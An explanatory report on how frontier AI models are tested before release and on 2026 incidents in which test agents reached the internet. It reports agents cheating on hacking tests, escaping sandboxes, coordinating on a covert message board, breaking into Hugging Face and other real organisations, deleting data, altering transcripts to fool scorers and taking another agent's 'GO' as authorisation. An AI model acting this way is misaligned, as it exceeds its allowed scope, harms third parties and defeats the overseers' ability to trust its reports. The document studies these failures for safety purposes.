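# Testing frontier AI models before release after the 2026 incidents of unsanctioned behaviour

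## What pre-release testing is and how it was done until mid-2026

Pre-release testing examines an AI model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before the public can use it. It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers and governments worry that such a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that it could act on its own in ways people cannot easily oversee. The developer's own staff test the model while they are building it. Testing partners, the outside firms, non-profits and government institutes that a developer allows to test its models, usually do so in the last weeks before release.

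By mid-2026, developers commonly described new models as "tested before release". That summer, several such tests led AI agents to attack real organisations, and it became much more important to know what people could conclude from that description. The answer depends largely on how the tests worked before these incidents.

### Who does the testing

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, which outside organisations had tested its models: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. METR is a research non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can finish on their own. Apollo Research specialises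 in deception and loss of control. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a security firm that developers hire to build and run hacking tests.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside testers as a protection against "self-confirmation". *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, distinguishes between checking how the developer ran its own tests and applying independent methods to the same model. A partner who only checks the developer's work will tend to miss whatever the developer never thought to test.

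Almost all pre-release access for outside testers is voluntary. Apollo Research (2026) reports that several companies have chosen to give some outsiders this access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes it as being at the developer's discretion. The nearest thing to a rule is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to give outside testers "appropriate" access and, for most tests, at least 20 business days.

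What counts as appropriate is open to argument. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, or permission to train the model further on the testers' own data. White-box access opens everything, down to the activations, the internal signals that a model computes on its way to an answer. Outsiders mostly get the black box. (That is less shallow than it sounds, since it can include a version of the model without safety training.)

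Outside testers also get little time with a model. They had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the longest continuous stretch listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) is between two and three weeks. All of these periods are shorter than the European figure of twenty business days, or four weeks. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Testers also lose some of that time to practical problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists very low limits on how fast testers may query a model, and developers updating the model partway through testing, which invalidates earlier results.

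Developers have reasons to be careful, since a tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or a method for getting round the filters. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on consultations with 39 experts to map which kinds of access carry which risks. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions borrowed from other industries, such as temporary accounts and audit trails, can probably deal with these risks. It seems plausible that such precautions would protect secrets, but it is less clear that they would solve the problem of time, since every extra week of testing may delay a release.

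### A cyber test from start to finish

Hacking tests are the clearest example of the method. The basic form is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A tester builds a simulated computer system with a weakness and hides the flag, typically a string of letters and numbers, behind that weakness. The tester also sets the scope, meaning which systems the model may access and which actions it may take.

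All of this runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. A sandbox with an internet connection is much less isolated than one without.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the tester next wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that offers the model tools such as a command line, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. An AI model that uses tools to work through many steps on its own is called an agent. The prompt sets out what the agent should look for, which tools it has and what the rules are. After that, no human guides it. The run ends when the agent submits the right flag, gives up or uses up its budget, which is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

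Scoring requires no judgement, because the agent either found the flag or didn't. The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task, often five or ten times, and report a success rate. They also keep a transcript of each run, which records the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and their results. A person or another model has to read the transcript, because the score doesn't show whether the agent solved the task legitimately or cheated.

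A cyber range applies the same idea to a whole simulated network. The most important one for 2026 is AISI's "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network. The agent has to reach a protected internal database and copy out sensitive data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps in 9 milestones, in which the agent works in a virtual environment with a standard set of security tools and may use up to 100 million tokens per run. The milestones let testers see how far a model got even if it didn't finish the attack.

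Testers use ranges because results on single tasks are misleading. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well at individual tasks, such as analysing a network, but fail when they have to carry out several in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

### What testers try to find out

Testers may want to know a model's capability (the most it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do when left to choose), or whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that a developer adds to a released model to block misuse. Testing each of the three requires a different set-up, and the set-ups are partly incompatible.

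A capability test works best with the safeguards off. If a model refuses to attempt an attack, the tester does not learn whether it could have carried one out, and somebody may find a way round the refusal after release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI therefore asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model, one without the training that makes it decline harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to switch the filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks).

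The models are given internet access for the same reason. UK AISI has explained that it tests models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, which include access to the open internet, and that the public does not get models in this state. Realism is the degree to which a test matches the conditions of real use or a real attack. This kind of realism creates a risk for bystanders, because the tester takes the model in its least restrained form, sets it an offensive goal and gives it a route to the outside world. Bystanders then depend on containment, the measures that stop a tested model from affecting systems or people outside the test.

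In propensity tests, by contrast, the tester wants ordinary conditions and no encouragement, for instance to see whether the model takes unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the scope its operators intended. A persistent difficulty is evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise or believe that it is being tested and behave differently because of it. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

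In safeguard tests, the filters are back on and skilled people try to get past them. AISI did some of this for GPT-5 alongside its capability tests, but the two kinds of test measure different things. A model's hacking ability doesn't show how easily people can talk their way past its filters. Readers can't tell from the phrase "tested by AISI" whether AISI tested a model's capabilities, its safeguards or both.

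### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that capability tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show testers where its limit lies.

A test can understate a model's ability. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. Project Naptime later gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Testers call drawing out such hidden ability "elicitation", and no one has a principled way to tell when it is complete.

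A model may fail a test because the scaffold is weak, the token budget is too small, or the task itself is broken. It might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's findings, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but AISI had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously.

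Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing of the current kind cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, which is strictly correct. But they concede that testers don't need one in the case of misuse if they are better than any likely attacker at getting results out of the model, though they doubted that anyone met this standard in 2024. If a strong team with weeks of access and permission to fine-tune fails to elicit a dangerous capability, that is some evidence that attackers would fail too. The same failure after a few days of black-box prompting is little evidence. The value of outside testers' reassuring results therefore depends largely on the length and depth of their access.

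Successes also need careful interpretation. A model that takes over a practice network may not do as well against a real one, and it may have cheated.

"Tested by a government institute" means that the institute had some access to some version of the model for some length of time. If the institute reports that the model succeeded at a task, the model can do at least that. The phrase does not mean that the institute found the model safe or approved its release, or that customers got the version it tested. In its 2024 lessons, AISI called the science "too nascent" for outside tests to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

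### From the first tests to spring 2026

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, and AISI began its own testing that November. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found no sign that METR had received special access to any model since GPT-4 and Claude 2. The only recent case it found of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside tester was Google DeepMind's arrangement with AISI. In that case, it reported, DeepMind left the safety training in place and did not allow fine-tuning.

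Later in 2024 AISI reported several pre-release tests, and its early lessons included a plan for fitting them into a developer's schedule. Automated tests would come first and take a few days. If the results were worrying, AISI would spend another week or two on tests with more manual work, and a large jump in ability would justify several weeks with human experts. To save time, AISI wrote and approved its experiments, and drafts of its reports, before the model arrived. It called the plan an ideal it had yet to reach. A week of access, such as testers later got for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is too short for the last stage.

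Agents were harder to test. The government institutes had formed an international network in November 2024, and nine of its ten members (all but the United States) ran a joint exercise to work out how to test agents. Australia's Department of Industry announced the exercise in July 2025 in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, and the report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. The participants wanted to improve testing methods, so they paid little attention to which model scored best.

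The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information gave the agents only synthetic tools, which imitated actions such as sending money without performing them. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this made the tests somewhat less realistic, but say it avoided unanticipated real-world effects. The cyber part used 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from one benchmark and 79 tasks from an easier one, with ten attempts at each. When the participants reviewed the transcripts, they found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may well have lowered the scores. The report therefore advises testers to check that every task can be solved.

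Another of its findings looks more important now than it probably did then. The participants removed one of the agents' tools while the prompt still listed it as available. Performance fell a little, but the agents mostly found a simple way to do the same job with whatever tool remained.

### The Mythos Preview results

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking for general release and offered to only about 50 companies. UK AISI had tested it beforehand, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps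 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI was careful about what followed from this. The range had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real networks often have, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started with access to the network already in hand. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, and that it could not say whether the model would manage against well-defended ones. (Twenty hours is also short by professional standards. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the firm puts a complete offensive operation at weeks or months of expert effort.)

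Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later saved version of the model, tested in May, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

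With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint, so AISI's April result was accurate but described a weaker model than the one in use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of the public disagreement about the model to confusion between the two versions, since some testers had run their benchmarks on the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5.

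The tests were also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the newest models. To compare models over time, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what they can do. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the task length at which they begin to fail. In the joint exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens had produced almost no extra successes. Mythos Preview, however, was still improving at 100 million, so a budget that is ample for one generation of models can hide much of what the next can do.

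AISI and others concluded that tests had to become more realistic. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score too high for a test to tell them apart. It recommends environments with active defenders, which AISI was already planning.

### What the institutes had agreed on by July

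In February 2026 UK AISI reported that the network's members agreed they needed to test whole AI systems, not just the model, but had not yet decided how. The network, by then called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first joint guidance in late July.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) gives sensible guidance on a narrow task, the automated scoring of a model's answers on existing benchmarks. It advises testers to decide in advance what they are measuring, tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, and record whether safeguards were on or off and why. If a model writes that it seems to be in a test, testers should report that next to the score, bearing in mind that a model may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

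The document leaves out much of what matters to this history. The network expressly excluded tests of agents, propensities and safeguards, and referred readers to other publications for some of them. It also excluded the interpretation of results. UK AISI says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that members will give agents particular attention in the next round.

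The guidance does briefly mention containment. NAAIMES advises "disabling internet access where not essential" and sandboxing carefully, but mainly to stop a model from cheating by looking up the answers, which would spoil the score. The advice also leaves open how to contain a model when testers want to know what a well-equipped attacker could do with it, because they will regard internet access as essential.

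### All five models cheated

On 21 July, UK AISI published a study called *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it falls outside the task's scope or breaks the task's explicit rules. The term doesn't necessarily imply that the model intended to deceive.

The tasks were AISI's usual capture-the-flag exercises, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model checked the reasoning and actions in each run and flagged any step that broke the limits. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. The published rates are minimums because the monitor may still miss some cheating.

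All five models cheated in some of their runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the figures, each from 475 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

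That is about 67 runs for the worst model and 37 for the best. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others probed the testing software for the answer, or attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on. More capable models did not cheat more often. UK AISI suspects that the details of each model's training matter more than ability, but five models from two developers are too few to confirm this.

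Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning was not reliable evidence either. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The one solid inference from a capability test is that a model that passes has the ability tested, and this holds only if the model did the task without cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any of them, but it may have missed some cheating. Cheating had already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking for it takes time, and outside testers have little time before a release.

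In one run, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that it had no solution. Seah and colleagues had warned against unsolvable tasks because they make a model look weaker than it is. In this case, the model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert. It did no damage and no information leaked, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

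## OpenAI's internal tests reach Hugging Face, May to August 2026

On 21 July 2026, the day UK AISI published its study of cheating, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much more serious case. During OpenAI's hacking tests, AI agents had escaped their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### A sandbox with one opening

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a specified weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a flag. As is usual in capability tests, OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that block hacking requests in its products. It also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do.

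Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety research group Redwood Research, attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model. Most of the attack therefore came from a test of a model that OpenAI never intended to release, though OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol through the same benchmark.

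In its first public account, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. But agents sometimes needed to install extra software, so their sandboxes could reach a shared internal server that supplied it, and that server was connected to the internet to download the software. Many of the agents used the same login. In practice, the isolation of tens of thousands of agents, both from the internet and from one another, depended on the security of a single piece of third-party software.

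### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the 37-page technical report that accompanied it on 26 August trace the trouble to training runs in the spring. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying and attempted to get online through the software server. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

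Around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the activity continued. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator's control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym. OpenAI says these staff recognised both the improvised message board and the agents' use of the server to get further into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

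The agents' traffic knocked out the server on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. Its staff found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and blocked the flaws they knew about, then started a rebuilt server, which also erased the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or see how much the communication between agents mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier. The repairs would have made sense against a human intruder, who loses access when the victim closes the security hole and changes the passwords. But OpenAI then restarted the tests with a research model that had been in training while the board and the internet access were available. The earliest runs that METR examined began at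 about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet roughly three hours later, according to OpenAI's timeline.

### Hugging Face notices first

The agents soon set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. On 9 July they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and shared them with the other agents.

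Between 11 and 13 July, the agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to high-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion from several signals together. It uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts. Staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. They could tell that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack, but not which model it was or whose.

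The attacking models were running with their safeguards reduced for a test. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An alert that day about unusual account activity led staff to start shutting ExploitGym down.

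On 20 July it became clear that OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same intruder. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference that the staff then learned Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

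Hugging Face had therefore shut the agents out a week before OpenAI knew they had broken in. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation was about the agents' attack on OpenAI itself, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server. A tester that has seen no sign of harm outside its own systems may not have looked in the right place.

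### The causes OpenAI named

Some of the behaviour had earned rewards in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. OpenAI later reviewed its models' reasoning and found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says it fixes most such loopholes, but that it is hard to separate them from acceptable shortcuts because a clever shortcut is sometimes what a user wants.

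Impossible tasks also played a large part in the incident. Before it, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some of this is to be expected, since an agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask for help. But agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned, and OpenAI concluded that they rarely gave up and instead tried riskier methods as they went on. Faulty tasks can lower a model's score, and in this case they also made the agents more dangerous. OpenAI now wants models to report that a task is broken, or to stop safely.

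The share of tasks that were impossible is less certain. METR estimates 30–40%, well above the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. Both figures could be right, because METR counts a task as impossible if no one can solve it through the specified weakness, whereas OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. OpenAI's models may therefore have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route.

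The remaining cause was the agents' influence on one another. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised this to channels of their own. The models were also too ready to adopt goals from other agents. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

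### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment from the company. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, where some 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR disagrees with OpenAI mainly about the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that days before the attack, the agents had developed, within four hours, a universal cheat that let them work out the flag for any task. Having read the paper describing ExploitGym, however, they expected the automated scorer to check *how* they had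 got the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its source code, and for roughly 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, but the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. In August, OpenAI still named looking up solutions as a primary driver, but it also acknowledged that many agents kept attacking after they had the correct flag, which brought its account closer to the investigators' than it had been in July.

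OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no scorer that checked how an agent had obtained its flag, although the agents expected one. They could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. Without that check, the test could also have recorded cheating as hacking skill.

On METR's account, the agents already had the solutions, and the prospect of a check for cheating led them to attack outside systems and tamper with evidence. Their motive matters for test design because hiding the solutions better might have been enough if the agents had been after them. Testers still need checks for cheating, but it would be a mistake to rely on them for containment, since a check may give a persistent agent a new target.

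The tampering is a particular problem because testers rely on transcripts to check whether a score is genuine. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations METR found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at human readers. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means that no agent managed to rewrite existing entries. METR found no evidence of such rewriting either.

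The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI points out that some refused to take part and a few acted to stop others from copying private data, but these cases were rare. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in.

OpenAI and METR agreed on the investigation's seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. But OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential material. METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions this way, except where its report notes otherwise. There was far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing, and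 they could not rule out that it had misled them.

They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or how OpenAI had handled the warnings. The public has only OpenAI's account of both. That account is mostly unflattering to the company, which makes it harder to doubt.

### What OpenAI left undisclosed

OpenAI was slow to give details. When Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account on 29 July, OpenAI had added only a seven-point update to its original announcement (Fortune, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that even after the August report, OpenAI had not released the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR described the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Forlini also noted that the technical report left out the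 agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat, although the company's shorter post of the same day quotes several.

OpenAI says that on-call staff advised against stopping the test after the alert of 27 June, but it doesn't say why, which is a more important omission. It says it is still reviewing its response to the early signs. Without the staff's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they misjudged the danger, lacked the authority to stop a costly experiment or followed a rule that didn't cover this kind of event.

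The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, and the research model never was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

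### Which protections the test could have kept

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before relying on it, but had no second barrier in case the sandbox failed. It had also left off several protections that its commercial products have, including filters, which would have defeated the purpose of the test.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that customers would rarely have seen such behaviour and that it depended heavily on conditions OpenAI could change. Whether the same instructions would have lowered the models' scores on legitimate hacking is worth testing.

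A monitor can read an agent's reasoning without limiting what the agent can do. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and those who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

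OpenAI has since extended monitoring to tests of its most capable models. The incident also prompted other developers to review their own records. Axios reports that within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

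## Outside testers' environments prove open, July to September 2026

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for any case in which its model Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three break-ins at real organisations, all of which had started in test environments built by the security firm Irregular.

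Until then, scrutiny had focused mostly on how developers ran their own tests. It now extended to their testing partners, and within days UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had been targeting strangers on the internet.

### A connection nobody had closed

Irregular's exercises were ordinary capture-the-flag tasks, each with a fictional target. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two firms and says neither knew about the open connection until the July review. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without their public filters, as is usual in capability tests, but kept their safety training.

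OpenAI's agents had needed a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox, whereas Claude only had to notice that its internet connection worked. Claude then got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Modest hacking skills are therefore enough when a test is online and a system within reach has a weak password, which makes them a poor reason to contain a model less strictly.

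Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. Developers run so many of these tests that behaviour far too rare to show up in ten attempts at a task can still happen several times a year.

### What happened to the organisations

Irregular had given one of its fictional companies a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model identified the company as real and continued the attack. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account had left out.

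Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, to get its fictional target to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. If so, one firm was breached despite taking this precaution. Nobody intervened in the run, which ended when the session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

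In the remaining case, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

On 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face had found its intruder without help, but it is a technology company that watches its systems closely. Many organisations would probably never learn that a model being tested elsewhere had broken into their systems unless the tester told them.

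### A wider search and a fourth case

Anthropic had chosen speed over completeness, using an AI agent to select which transcripts to search. The agent missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet. Staff found these tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The tests included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this incident was no worse than the others.

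It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is a much stronger result than July's, though it does not rule out milder cases. It also depends on one Claude model judging the conduct of others. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. The wider search did catch that case, but four known incidents are a small sample for checking a search of this size.

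Anthropic says all four incidents happened in evaluations that it regularly runs before a release. Opus 4.6 had been tested before its release, and by April UK AISI was using it as a comparison in its report on Mythos Preview. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that one of the tests of an earlier version had ended in a break-in, even though the evidence was in a transcript. Each run in the four incidents took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a tester may have a lot of text to review.

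### OpenAI's and Meta's models in the same firm's tests

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. On 29 July it told OpenAI that something similar had happened to an OpenAI model. According to the account OpenAI published on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026), the prompt again said there was no internet access, a misconfiguration again left the connection open, and the fictional target's name again matched a real address. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it.

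This case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case, so both models may have been doing the same exercise, though neither company names the site. When OpenAI published, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still going on. Irregular had paused the tests and added safeguards to the environment.

Less is known about a case involving Meta. On 5 August a Meta spokesperson confirmed that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta also confirmed the case to Fortune (2026).

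The news site The Information first identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, released in July. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) still listed that identification as unconfirmed. Meta settled the question later in August by naming Muse Spark 1.1 in the title of a post. UK AISI's study *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites the post.

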